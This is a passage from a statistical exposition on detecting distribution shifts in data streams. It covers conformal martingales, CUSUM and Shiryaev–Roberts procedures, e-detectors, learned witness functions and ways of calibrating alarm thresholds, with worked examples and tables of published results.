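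Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone makes the bettor rich. When nothing changes,

P∞(S_n ≥ c for some n) ≤ 1/c.

If the bettor stops on reaching a wealth of c, the expected wealth is still at most 1. The expected wealth is also at least c times the probability of ever reaching c, so that probability is at most 1/c. An alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore has a probability of false alarm (PFA) of at most 1%, however long the stream runs.

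*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses bets of the form f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε equal to −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1 the factor is 1.5 − p, which is above 1 when the p-value is below 0.5. The table applies this bet to the ten deliveries, with every u_n set to 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Delivery | Score | p-value | Factor 1.5 − p | Wealth S | Lowest wealth so far | S ÷ lowest |
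|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.09 | 0.78 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.17 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.29 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 0.78 | 1.42 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.06 | 1.44 | 1.59 | 0.78 | 2.04 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.06 | 1.44 | 2.30 | 0.78 | 2.94 |
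| 10 | 8 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 2.99 | 0.78 | 3.82 |

After the bridge closes, the bettor wins four bets in a row and more than triples the wealth, but it is still far below 100. A bet of this kind can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, so reaching 100 takes at least 12 bets.

The last column is the conformal version of CUSUM. It raises an alarm when the current wealth is at least c times an earlier low. In logarithms, the condition is

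log S_n − min(log S₀, …, log S_n) ≥ log c,

which is a margin of log c above a running minimum. Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017), in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, compute the left-hand side with the ordinary CUSUM recursion. The bet f(p_n) takes the place of the likelihood ratio, so the monitor needs neither the old distribution nor the new one. For c = 2, the alarm comes at delivery 8.

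### From an e-detector to an average run length

Volkhonskiy and colleagues thought that measuring from the running minimum cost them the theoretical guarantee, and checked their false alarms by simulation. A guarantee does exist, for the ARL instead of the PFA. *Testing randomness* (2019) derives it for conformal CUSUM from the corresponding result for the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, put the argument in a general form. They define an e-detector as a statistic M that is never negative and satisfies

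E∞[M_τ] ≤ E∞[τ]

for every stopping time τ. On an unchanged stream, its expected value when the operator stops is therefore at most the expected number of observations, whatever rule the operator uses to decide when to stop.

Now raise an alarm at T, the first time that M reaches 1/α. If there is a positive chance that T is infinite, the ARL is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise M_T is at least 1/α on every stream (ignoring those of probability zero), and so

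1/α ≤ E∞[M_T] ≤ E∞[T] = ARL.

The conformal Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is an e-detector. It works like the savings account in the classical version, with f(p_n) in place of the likelihood ratio, so the expected balance at any stopping time is again at most the expected number of deposits. The conformal CUSUM statistic is the current value of the most valuable deposit. Since this can't exceed the whole balance, CUSUM never crosses a given threshold before Shiryaev–Roberts does, and its ARL is at least as long.

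The same threshold therefore gives different guarantees in different monitors. At a threshold of 100, the original test martingale has a PFA of at most 1%, while conformal CUSUM has an ARL of at least 100 and will usually raise a false alarm eventually. A weighted average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so an operator unsure which bet to use can average the e-detectors for several bets without weakening the guarantee.

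### Red wine after white

Bets on conformal p-values date from 2003. *Retrain or not retrain* turned them into a method for deciding when to retrain a prediction model. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality ratings of 1,000 white wines, then ran the monitors on another 1,000 white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. The bettor could switch between the three values of ε. The table gives the median number of red wines up to the alarm over 1,000 repetitions.

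| Score | Test martingale, threshold 100 | Conformal CUSUM, threshold 10,000 | Conformal Shiryaev–Roberts, threshold 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a neural network, with its sign | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| Size of the same error | 88 | 88 | 81 |
| Error of a support vector model, with its sign | 156 | 156 | 142 |
| Size of the same error | 720 | 721 | 562 |
| Distance to the nearest training wine | 29 | 29 | 27 |

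The choice of score affected the delay far more than the choice of procedure. Removing the sign of the error added 33 wines to the test martingale's delay for the neural network and 564 for the support vector model. With the support vector model, at least a quarter of the repetitions had no alarm before the red wines ran out. The fastest score uses only the wine's chemistry and would also react to a change that didn't make the model's predictions worse.

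In some runs the wealth stopped growing after several hundred red wines, which Vovk and colleagues call decay. Each new score joins the ranking, so the monitor eventually compares red wines mostly with other red wines, and the p-values become nearly uniform again. A conformal monitor that doesn't detect a change early may therefore never detect it.

### The cost of old wealth

On an unchanged stream the expected wealth stays at 1, but the typical wealth shrinks. This is because the logarithm of the factor that multiplies the wealth at each step has a negative mean for any real bet, as the log-likelihood ratio does in CUSUM before a change. If the change comes late, the wealth is already close to zero, and gains after the change must make up the earlier losses before they count towards an alarm.

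Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the resulting delay can grow in proportion to the change time. In their example, the bettor even knows the distribution of the scores after the change and bets accordingly. Each observation before the change lowers the log wealth by 0.041 on average, and no observation after it can raise the log wealth by more than 0.459. Recovery therefore takes at least 0.041/0.459, or about 9%, as many observations as came before the change. If the change comes after 10,000 observations, recovery takes at least about 900. For a change after T observations, the leading term of the best achievable delay is (log T)/KL, or about 227 here, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written as I in the CUSUM formulas.

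Conformal CUSUM measures wealth from its lowest point, which removes this problem if the bettor always makes the same bet, but not if the wealth is a mixture of several bets. In another of their examples, half of the starting wealth goes on a strong bet that the scores will rise and half on a weaker bet that they will fall. When nothing changes, the weaker bet loses more slowly, and after 1,000 observations it typically holds e³¹ times as much as the stronger one. If the scores then rise, nearly all the wealth is on the wrong bet, and the right one needs about 340 observations to catch up. When the change comes after about √ARL observations, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay of the standard conformal CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts procedures can be at least of order √ARL.

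Their remedy is to start a new mixture at every observation, dividing its wealth among the bets as the first mixture did. A mixture that starts just after the change has no losses from before it. The monitor multiplies the wealth of the mixture that started at observation k by a weight w_k, and takes either the sum or the maximum over all starting points. If the weights add up to at most 1, raising an alarm when this value reaches 1/α keeps the PFA at or below α. If every weight is 1, the sum and the maximum are e-detectors, and a threshold of γ guarantees an ARL of at least γ.

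Under a PFA limit, the weights have to shrink, so a late change needs more evidence. But they can shrink only slightly faster than 1/k, which adds about log T to the required log wealth, so the delay's leading term is log T/KL. Under an ARL guarantee, the leading term is log ARL/KL, the same as for classical CUSUM, which requires both distributions to be known. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove matching lower bounds for late changes.

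To reach these bounds, the monitor also has to learn how to bet. It divides the stream into short blocks, records which ranks were common in the last block, and reorders the ranks in the next block so that those come highest. It then bets on high ranks. The reordering depends only on earlier ranks, so the p-values remain independent and uniform when the distribution doesn't change.

The published simulations tested a simpler version with a single fixed bet, f(p) = 0.15·p^(−0.85). The scores followed a standard normal distribution for the first T observations, then their mean rose by 1.2. Each row of the table summarises 50 streams, which ran for 5T observations after the change.

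| Quiet observations T | Streams with an alarm, standard | Streams with an alarm, restarted | Median delay, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | no alarm |
| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 1,500 | 0% | 94% | 38.5 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

The standard martingale fails completely because of its fixed bet. On an unchanged stream, this bet lowers the log wealth by 1.05 per observation, so the typical wealth after 1,000 observations is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵. If small p-values mark high scores, the log wealth rises by only about 0.28 per observation after the change. Recovery would take 3,700 observations at that rate, but the rate decays much sooner. A restarted martingale must reach a log wealth of about 13 at a PFA limit of 5%. This takes about 46 observations at the same rate, roughly in line with the simulated median of 37. The limit log T/KL is 9.6 observations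 here, and most of the difference comes from the fixed bet. The simulations therefore support restarting but do not show how well the learned bets perform.

False alarms were much rarer than the guarantee allows. With the probability of a false alarm limited to 10%, the standard martingale raised a false alarm on 0.8% of 1,000 unchanged streams, each with 2,000 observations, and the restarted version did so on 0.1%.

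The low detection rate after 250 quiet observations reflects a limit on all such monitors. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that if T stays fixed, no monitor with a PFA of at most α for every distribution can guarantee more than an α chance of ever detecting an arbitrary change. A stream that changes after 250 observations differs from a stream drawn entirely from the new distribution only in its first 250 observations. The optimal delays therefore apply only when the quiet period is long compared with the delay.

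The learned version also requires a lot of computation. As published, it updates every bet from every starting point at each step, about 500,000 updates at observation 1,000. With a single fixed bet, the weighted sum needs only one multiplication per observation. The nonconform package, described in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), already includes a restarted martingale.

### Learning what to look for

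Ranking requires a single score, and for text or images the operator may not know which score would reveal the next change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that reducing an observation to a score can lower the KL divergence and never raises it, so a badly chosen score lengthens the delay. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor revise its score as data arrive. Each round of their betting game has three steps:

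1. From the earlier observations, the bettor chooses a witness function, which should give high values after a change and low values before it.
2. The next observation X arrives. The return r is the witness function's value for X minus its average over a calibration set, which contains m observations from before monitoring began.
3. The statistic becomes M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λr), where λ is the size of the bet (0.5 in the experiments). The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α.

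Suppose the witness function gives a new restaurant review a value of 0.8 and the calibration reviews an average of 0.5. The return is the difference, 0.3, and a statistic of 10 becomes 11 × 1.15 = 12.65.

If the calibration average equalled the true average before the change, M would be an e-detector. Any difference between the two introduces a small error, but Zhou and colleagues prove that this error vanishes as m grows, so the ARL is at least 1/α in the limit. The proof requires independent observations and a witness function chosen without looking at the calibration set. It also limits how complex the witness functions can be, because a very flexible class would always contain some whose calibration average is far from the true one.

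They compared several ways to choose the witness function. One bettor fits a classifier to embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text or image). Another has a large language model propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere, and bets on the questions whose answers seem to have changed. An ensemble averages the two statistics. The comparison monitors used the conformal Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with fixed scores.

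- **Restaurant reviews:** The share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The language-model bettor was the fastest and only slightly slower than a monitor that knew the direction of the change in advance. A fixed score based on a written description of the change was surprisingly slow.
- **Bird photographs:** The share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% in one test, and the share with white crowns from 30% to 95% in another. The ensemble was the fastest in both, followed by the language-model bettor.
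- **Clinical notes:** An AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco drafts notes that rheumatologists then edit. The data were the edits to 300 notes from the 60 days before a model update in February 2026 and to 190 from the 60 days after. The ensemble and the embedding bettor were the fastest, and every adaptive monitor was much faster than the fixed ones.

The language model's questions also helped explain the scribe's change. Questions about unneeded content applied to an average of 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it, which agreed with the doctors' reports. The hospital's AI team found this monitor easier to act on than the embedding monitor, although it was slower.

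The false-alarm evidence is less complete. Zhou and colleagues ran the monitors that use no language model on 100 unchanged streams for each review and bird setting, and found ARLs consistent with the targets or above them. They did not run the language-model bettor on unchanged streams because of the cost, and argue that it inherits the guarantee because the model only selects features from past data. They ran no such check on the clinical notes. They also drew the quiet observations in every stream at random from a pool, which removes any seasonal pattern or correlation between neighbouring notes.

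### Small calibration sets

Zhou and colleagues tested calibration sets of m = 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 simulated observations. The measured ARL exceeded its target in every case except the smallest set with the largest target, 10,000. They chose m = 30 for their experiments.

A monitor can raise false alarms early even when the ARL is above the target, because the ARL averages over many calibration sets and an operator has only one. In the simulation with a fixed witness function, the average of 30 calibration values has a standard error of about 0.04. If that average is too low by 0.04, M grows by an extra 2% per observation, and its expected value reaches 300 after 97 observations instead of 300, and 10,000 after 267. If the average is too high by the same amount, the expected value never exceeds 49, and false alarms become very rare. The very long runs from such calibration sets can keep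 the ARL high while monitors calibrated on other sets raise alarms early. A witness function that keeps changing has a different calibration error each time, so the errors may partly cancel out.

When a detector uses ranks, a poor training set makes changes harder to detect but doesn't cause more false alarms. This is because the training set determines how to score an observation, while the rank compares the scores of stream observations with each other. Volkhonskiy and colleagues used training sets of only one to five observations to define their score, and their simulations showed no loss of validity.

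### Seasons and correlation

A stream may not be exchangeable even when nothing has changed. Suppose the courier firm records one score a day and its errors are one standard deviation higher every winter. For exchangeable scores, a conformal CUSUM with the bet 1.5 − p and a threshold of 10,000 has a guaranteed ARL of at least 10,000 days, or 27 years. But if monitoring starts in spring, the log wealth rises by about 0.21 per day once winter begins and reaches the margin of 9.2 after about 44 days. The order of the scores does matter, so the alarm is correct in that sense, but it is a false alarm for a firm that expects winter every year.

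Correlation can also cause false alarms without any seasonal pattern. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, monitored models that forecast the next 96 values of a series, together with a program that keeps correcting the forecasts. Two forecasts made one step apart share 95 of their 96 target values, so their errors are closely related. In a simulation where nothing changed, a conformal test martingale with a PFA limit of 5% raised an alarm on 2 or 3 of 60 streams when the targets were independent, and on 58 or 59 when they overlapped.

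The martingale did as badly on real weather, traffic and electricity data, raising an alarm in all 180 runs. If the scores were exchangeable, the 5% limit would allow about nine. Some of these streams may really have changed. But when Han and colleagues kept only every 96th score, so that the targets no longer overlapped, the alarm rate fell from 63% to 3% under one feedback schedule and from 67% to 4% under another. This suggests that correlation caused most of the alarms. However, spacing out the scores slows detection. With hourly data, a monitor would receive one score every four days, so a change that takes 20 scores to detect would take 80 days.

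A model that is still learning can also break the guarantee. In another of their simulations, the noise was independent and nothing changed, but the correcting program was still estimating the noise level. Its scores rose as the estimate settled, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs. With the noise level held fixed, it raised one in at most 3 of 60 runs. Lengthening the warm-up to 2,000 steps removed all the alarms.

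Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, are more optimistic about correlated data, arguing that a well-trained model learns the predictable patterns in a stream and leaves errors that are close to independent. They derive an ARL guarantee for a CUSUM on those errors. Their argument is plausible for forecasts one step ahead, but it fails for the overlapping forecasts of Han and colleagues, where even the errors of models that never updated set off the monitor. An operator can check for this problem by running the monitor on past errors in their original order, since shuffling them would hide the correlation.

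Another solution is to define "unchanged" more broadly. The e-detectors of Shin and colleagues do not require independent or identically distributed observations. In their basketball example, the Cleveland Cavaliers count as unchanged while their expected points difference is −1 or lower. The only other assumption is that no game ends with a difference of more than 80 points. With a threshold that guarantees an ARL of 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, the monitor detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. The courier firm could count its errors as unchanged while their expected size is at most the usual winter level. Winter would then no longer break the guarantee, but a summer deterioration that stayed below the winter level would not count as a change.

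## Setting the margin

Even with a guaranteed average run length (ARL), the operator still has to decide how many false alarms to accept. They can assign penalties to false alarms and to delay, then choose the margin that minimises the total. Alternatively, they can fix a tolerable false-alarm rate and find the margin that produces it on data with no shift.

### A margin from costs

Suppose a false alarm costs c_f, each observation of delay costs c_d, and real changes occur at a low rate of r per observation. The long-run cost per observation is then c_f/ARL + r·c_d·delay. For a CUSUM with a fairly large margin h, the ARL is about e^h/I and the delay about (h − 1)/I, where I is the average evidence per observation after the change. The cost becomes

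c_f·I·e^(−h) + r·c_d·(h − 1)/I.

Setting its derivative with respect to h to zero gives the best margin,

h* = log(c_f/(r·c_d)) + 2 log I,

which grows with the logarithm of the cost ratio. If false alarms become ten times as expensive, or real changes ten times as rare, the best margin rises by only log 10, or 2.3.

Suppose the courier firm spends $50 investigating a false alarm, loses $5 on every delivery between a change and its detection, and faces one change per 2,000 deliveries. The cost ratio is 50 × 2,000/5 = 20,000. For a shift of one standard deviation, I is 0.5, so the continuous-time formulas give a best margin of 9.9 − 1.4 = 8.5. With separate normal scores, the usual correction for overshoot lowers the margin to about 7.3. The table shows what the firm would pay if it misjudged the cost of a false alarm by a factor of ten.

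| Guessed cost of a false alarm | Margin | ARL | Delay | False alarms, per 2,000 deliveries | Delay, per 2,000 deliveries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 6.2 | 986 | 10.4 | $101 | $52 | $154 |
| $50 (correct) | 8.5 | 9,981 | 15.0 | $10 | $75 | $85 |
| $500 | 10.8 | 99,976 | 19.6 | $1 | $98 | $99 |

The best margin depends only on the ratio of the cost of a false alarm to the cost of delay, so underestimating the first tenfold has the same effect as overestimating the second tenfold. Guessing a ratio ten times too high adds 16% to the total cost, while guessing one ten times too low adds 80%. False alarms multiply as the margin shrinks, but delay grows only linearly as it widens, so a firm that is unsure of its costs should choose the larger margin.

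The logarithm also appears when the CUSUM adds up something other than log-likelihood ratios. *Reinforcement Learning Design for Quickest Change Detection* (Cooper and Meyn, 2024) approximates the combined penalty for delay and false alarms as h/m + κe^(−υh), where h is the margin, m is the sum's average climb per observation after the change, κ is the weight on false alarms relative to delay, and υ measures how quickly a larger margin makes false alarms rarer. The best margin is then about log(κ)/υ. The penalty for a false alarm is κ for each observation by which it precedes the change, because an alarm shortly before the change can be useful, as when it warns a driver that the engine is about to fail. *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM* (Cooper and Meyn, 2024) adds ½ log log κ and a constant to log(κ) before dividing by υ, and in its numerical example this refined formula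 is accurate from κ = 25 upwards.

The costs are harder to obtain. *Control charts*, a paper on cost-based quality control, counts labour and possible delays as costs of a false alarm, and wasted product, lower reliability and contractual consequences as costs of a missed shift. It recommends estimating them from the experience of operators and managers.

The total cost changes little near the best margin. In the courier example, doubling the ARL raises the cost by only about 2%. Simpson and Keats (1994), in *Trade-Off Analysis vs. Constrained Optimization with an Economic Control Chart Model*, found the same for CUSUMs in factories, where they could also vary the sample size and the interval between samples. In an example about glass bottles, raising the ARL from 58 to 111 samples added 0.2% to the cost and increased the delay from 1.77 to 1.99. They recommend finding the cheapest design,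 then looking nearby for one with fewer false alarms or less delay. This partly answers an objection they cite, that the cheapest design may allow so many false alarms that staff keep adjusting a process that was working.

Their exact percentages are doubtful, however, because they used Lorenzen and Vance's 1986 general cost formula. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017) shows by simulation that this formula is wrong for monitors that accumulate past evidence, such as CUSUM.

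### Calibration on the maxima of null streams

An operator who cannot price a false alarm can limit its probability instead. A monitor raises an alarm within N observations exactly when the maximum of its statistic over those observations reaches the margin. The margin for a 5% chance of a false alarm is therefore the 95th percentile of that maximum when nothing changes. Calibration by simulation estimates it in three steps:

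1. Collect or generate many null streams of N observations each.
2. Run the monitor on each one with its alarm switched off, and record the highest value that the statistic reaches.
3. Set the margin at the value that 5% of these maxima exceed.

The Python package *gridcp* (Moen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) automates this procedure, using 20,000 null streams in its example. For a target ARL, it generates streams as long as the target and takes the 37th percentile of the maxima, because 37% of exponentially distributed waits are longer than the ARL. On 100,000 new streams per target, the measured ARLs were close to the targets of 10, 100 and 1,000, although the waits were visibly not exponential when the target was 10.

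Some monitors use a percentile of single values instead. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) compares a fraud model's recent scores with its earlier ones and suggests an alarm when the difference exceeds, for example, the 95th percentile of past differences. This threshold picks out the most unusual periods, but 5% of the differences exceed it even if nothing changes.

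Even a stricter percentile produces many false alarms over a long run. For a CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation, single values on an unchanged stream exceed w with probability of about e^(−w), so their 99.9th percentile is 6.9. That margin gives an ARL of about 2,000 observations. With one observation a minute, the operator would get about 22 false alarms in a 30-day month. Limiting the chance of any false alarm in the month to 5% requires a margin of 12.95, which raises the detection delay from 12 observations to 24.

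Percentiles of single values also do not account for the data that successive values share. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (2021) shows that a fixed threshold at the 90th percentile of the first test statistic corresponds to much higher percentiles at later steps, so false alarms are concentrated at the start. The paper's method uses simulation to set a separate threshold for each step, based only on the null streams that have not yet raised an alarm, which keeps the chance of a false alarm constant.

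With B null streams and a target probability of α, about αB of the maxima lie above the margin, and the relative error in the achieved probability is about 1/√(αB). For a 5% target, the error is about 14% with 1,000 streams and 3% with 20,000. Achieving a 10% error for a 0.1% target requires 100,000 streams. If each stream covers a month, that is more than 8,000 years of data, so nearly all the streams have to be simulated or resampled.

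A 1% target also needs at least 99 null streams because, by the same reasoning as for records, a new null stream exceeds the largest of B earlier maxima with probability 1/(B + 1). Estimating an ARL is easier because it uses the 37th percentile of the maxima, which is near the middle of their distribution. If the waits are exponential, about 170 streams, each as long as the target ARL, give an error of 10%.

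The calibrated false-alarm probability applies only up to the length of the null streams. To extend it, Moen and colleagues let the margin grow with time t, in proportion to log t + √(log t). A detector calibrated to 5% over 100 observations then stayed close to 5% over 10,000. In a simulation with 1,000-dimensional data, their detector with a growing margin and a 5% limit over 1,000 observations detected changes more slowly than one with a constant margin and an ARL of 1,000. Most of the difference comes from the stricter target, because an ARL of 1,000 allows a 63% chance of a false alarm over the same period.

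### Extrapolating from the highest scores

When null data are too scarce for a rare-alarm target, an operator can fit a curve to the highest scores and extend it. In the peaks-over-threshold method, the operator chooses a high cutoff u and models the amounts by which scores exceed it. Extreme value theory shows that, for a wide range of distributions and a high enough cutoff, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

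P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ is the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, zero an exponential one, and a negative ξ a tail with an upper limit. If a fraction p of the scores exceed u, the threshold that a single score exceeds with probability q is

x = u + (σ/ξ)·((p/q)^ξ − 1),

or u + σ log(p/q) when ξ is zero.

Suppose the courier firm has 10,000 errors from a period without changes, 500 of which exceed 12 minutes, so p is 0.05. A fit to these 500 gives σ = 2 and ξ = 0.1. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√500, or 0.05, so values from 0 to 0.2 are plausible.

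| Shape ξ | Threshold for 1 false alarm in 1,000 | Threshold for 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 minutes | 29.0 minutes |
| 0.1 | 21.6 minutes | 38.9 minutes |
| 0.2 | 23.9 minutes | 56.9 minutes |

At 1 in 1,000, about ten of the recorded errors lie above the threshold, and the uncertainty about ξ changes the threshold by only a few minutes. At 1 in 100,000, there are too few deliveries to check the threshold, and its highest plausible value is almost twice its lowest. If the firm used 38.9 minutes but ξ were 0.2, false alarms would be about seven times as frequent as intended. The table holds σ fixed, but a real fit would usually lower σ as ξ rises, which narrows the range somewhat. The formula also assumes that extreme scores have the same causes as ordinary high scores, so it can't account for a rare computer failure that never occurred in the 10,000 deliveries.

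In *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, a study of how to detect contamination in data streams, Asadi (2026) tested this kind of threshold on seven public datasets. The score measured how improbable an observation was under a mixture of normal distributions fitted to uncontaminated data. Asadi used the training scores to set thresholds for false-alarm rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, then measured the actual rates on other uncontaminated data.

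| Dataset | Dimensions | Actual rate, target 1% | Actual rate, target 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http | 3 | 0.96% | 0.01% |
| KDD-smtp | 3 | 1.06% | 0.07% |
| Mammography | 6 | 1.08% | 0.16% |
| Shuttle | 9 | 1.14% | 0.09% |
| Pendigits | 16 | 1.12% | 0.16% |
| Satellite | 36 | 1.78% | 0.38% |
| Optdigits | 64 | 4.13% | 1.21% |

The thresholds worked well up to 16 dimensions at the 1% target. On Optdigits, the rate was four times the target at 1% and twelve times at 0.1%, so the error grew as the threshold moved further into the tail. Asadi attributes the excess to the mixture model, which describes high-dimensional data poorly. Setting the threshold on scores from held-out data might reduce the excess. The stricter target also lowered the share of anomalies found in Mammography from 34% to 20%.

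Asadi tested no false-alarm rate below 1 in 1,000, although the method's main attraction is that it can extrapolate to rarer alarms. The smaller datasets could not have supported such a test, because Satellite and Optdigits each leave about 2,000 uncontaminated observations for testing, enough for only about two false alarms at 1 in 1,000. That rate is still high for a monitor that checks once a minute.

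### One null stream instead of thousands

Peaks-over-threshold gives the probability that a single value exceeds the threshold, but an operator usually needs the probability that the maximum of a long, correlated sequence does. Li, Xie and Song (2016), in *Data-Driven Threshold Machine*, estimate this from a single null stream of the monitor's statistic. Their method first draws values from the stream at random, which removes the correlation, and fits an extreme value distribution G to those above a high cutoff. It then uses the gaps between high values in the original stream to estimate the extremal index θ, which is one divided by the average size of a cluster of high values. The probability that the maximum stays below x is G(x)^θ, and the method sets the threshold to the x for which this equals 1 − α.

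In a simulated sequence with a correlation of 0.98 between neighbours, the estimate of θ was 0.246, so high values came in clusters of about four. With an exponential tail, ignoring such clusters would set the threshold 1.4σ too high and delay detection. In a change-detection example, Li and colleagues used 2,000 values to set a threshold for an average run length of 5,000 and obtained 5.54, compared with 5.35 from full simulation.

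This was a lenient test, since an ARL of 5,000 implies a 33% chance of an alarm within 2,000 observations. In another example, the method's threshold was 14.55 for a 1% false-alarm probability and 14.64 for 3%. A lower false-alarm probability requires a higher threshold, so the reversal must be due to estimation error. The simulation used for comparison had only 100 repetitions and was no better, giving a threshold of 13 for both probabilities.

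### Correlated and seasonal scores

When null streams come from recorded data, shuffling individual scores destroys any correlation and makes the margin too small. Block resampling preserves short-range correlation by joining randomly chosen stretches of consecutive scores. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) builds null streams for a CUSUM this way and uses the smallest margin that keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit. If no margin does, the method rejects that configuration of the monitor.

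The blocks must be longer than the pattern they are meant to preserve. By default, *gridcp* sets the block length to the cube root of the number of recorded observations. For a year of one-minute data, that gives blocks of 80 minutes, which break up any daily cycle. Moen and colleagues used the default on about two years of sound levels from a ventilation system. The monitor immediately detected each switch on or off, but it also reacted to smaller changes while the system was running, despite a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Those changes may be real, but short blocks would also make ordinary slow variation look like change.

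Longer blocks raise the margin and therefore the delay, as in the earlier CUSUM example with correlated scores. Modelling the correlation can reverse some of this increase. Romano, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *focus and focus-cpt*, provide a detector for scores that depend on the previous few scores. They warn against simply subtracting the predictable part of each score and monitoring the remainder, because the first few remainders after a change have a different average from later ones. Ignoring this difference makes recent changes harder to detect.

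When scores follow a daily cycle, Pinto and colleagues suggest comparing current scores with those from the same time on previous days, though they did not test this. With one score a minute, using only the same hour from five previous days shrinks the reference from 7,200 scores to 300. If the scores are independent, this makes the reference average about five times as uncertain, so the margin has to be larger.

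### Many streams at once

If the firm runs a separate CUSUM for each of 100 depots and wants no more false alarms in total than a single CUSUM would give, each one needs an ARL 100 times as long. This adds log 100, or 4.6, to the margin and 9.2 observations to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation. In the cost example, the delay would rise from 15 deliveries to 24. *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (2014) proves that, at very large ARLs, N parallel CUSUMs take at most (2/μ²) log N longer to detect a shift than the best possible procedure, even if the streams are correlated. For 100 streams and μ = 1, this bound is also 9.2.

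A firm that sets its margin by cost may not need this correction. If each false alarm costs $50 regardless of how many there are, and each depot has its own changes and delays, the best margin per depot is the same for 100 depots as for one. The correction matters when false alarms cost more as they accumulate, for example because staff can investigate only a few a day.

Dividing the permitted false-alarm probability equally among the monitors, known as a Bonferroni correction, keeps the total within the limit whatever the correlation between them. *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (2025) uses it for a detector with two statistics, allowing each 2.5% for a total of 5%. But if the streams usually rise together, the correction makes the margin larger than necessary. In the extreme case of 100 identical streams, it adds 9.2 observations of delay for no benefit.

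Joint calibration avoids this by recording the highest value reached by any monitor in each set of simultaneous null streams. When several statistics share a target ARL, *gridcp* divides each by its own threshold to put them on the same scale, then calibrates their joint maximum. Joint calibration requires null data that preserve the correlation between streams, and it can take a lot of computation. Li, Xie and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting changes in dynamic events over networks*, consider simulation impractical for large networks and derive an approximation to the ARL instead.

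### Freak values and shifted baselines

A single freak value can raise a running maximum permanently. One remedy is to take the maximum over only the last w observations, so that the freak value drops out after w more, but genuine highs then drop out too. If the scores are exchangeable and there is no margin, the next score exceeds the last w with probability 1/(w + 1), however long the stream has run. A window of 1,000 therefore produces one false alarm per 1,001 observations on average, whereas with the full history false alarms become steadily rarer.

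A window can also be too short to accumulate enough evidence, as with the generalised likelihood ratio procedure. Kuhn and colleagues show that a CUSUM restricted to recent observations keeps its delay close to the shortest possible at low false-alarm probabilities if the window is longer than h/I.

Gradual forgetting is an alternative to a window. The monitor lowers the stored maximum by a small amount c at every observation, which has the same effect on false alarms as an upward trend of c in the scores. For Gumbel scores with c = 0.01 and a margin of 2, the false-alarm rate settles at 1 in 736. Without forgetting, it would be 1 in 7,400 at observation 1,000. Raising the margin to 4.3 brings the rate with forgetting down to 1 in 7,400, but the monitor then detects fewer shifts. In the 100 observations after a jump of 3, it raises 0.05 alarms on average, compared with 0.15 for a monitor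 without forgetting and a margin of 2.

Resetting the monitor after each alarm also removes old extremes. But a new running maximum is based on very few scores, so the monitor needs a warm-up period without alarms. If false alarms occur every 10,000 observations on average and each warm-up lasts 500, false alarms alone would leave the monitor inactive about 5% of the time. Any change during a warm-up would also become part of the new baseline.

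A baseline that keeps updating can absorb a change even without a reset. By default, Pinto and colleagues compare about half a day of transactions with the three days before it. Within three and a half days of a lasting change, both windows contain only new data, and the difference between them disappears. This suits their aim of finding sudden changes over hours or days. But if a steady drift takes 35 days, the two windows differ by only 5% of the total change at any time, because their centres are 1.75 days apart.

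A frozen reference is collected once and never updated, so the whole change stays visible, but any error in the reference is permanent. If the courier firm estimates its normal error from 100 independent deliveries, the estimate has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations. An estimate that is too low by this amount reduces the ARL of the CUSUM in the cost example from about 10,000 to 2,800. Raising the margin from 8.5 to 10.1 restores the ARL, but adds about three deliveries to the detection delay if the estimate is correct.

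A compromise is to update the reference but leave a gap between it and the current scores longer than the expected delay. The monitor can then detect a sudden change before the new data enter the reference, but it can still miss a drift that is slow compared with the gap. With a frozen reference, even a harmless lasting change keeps triggering alarms until the operator replaces the reference.

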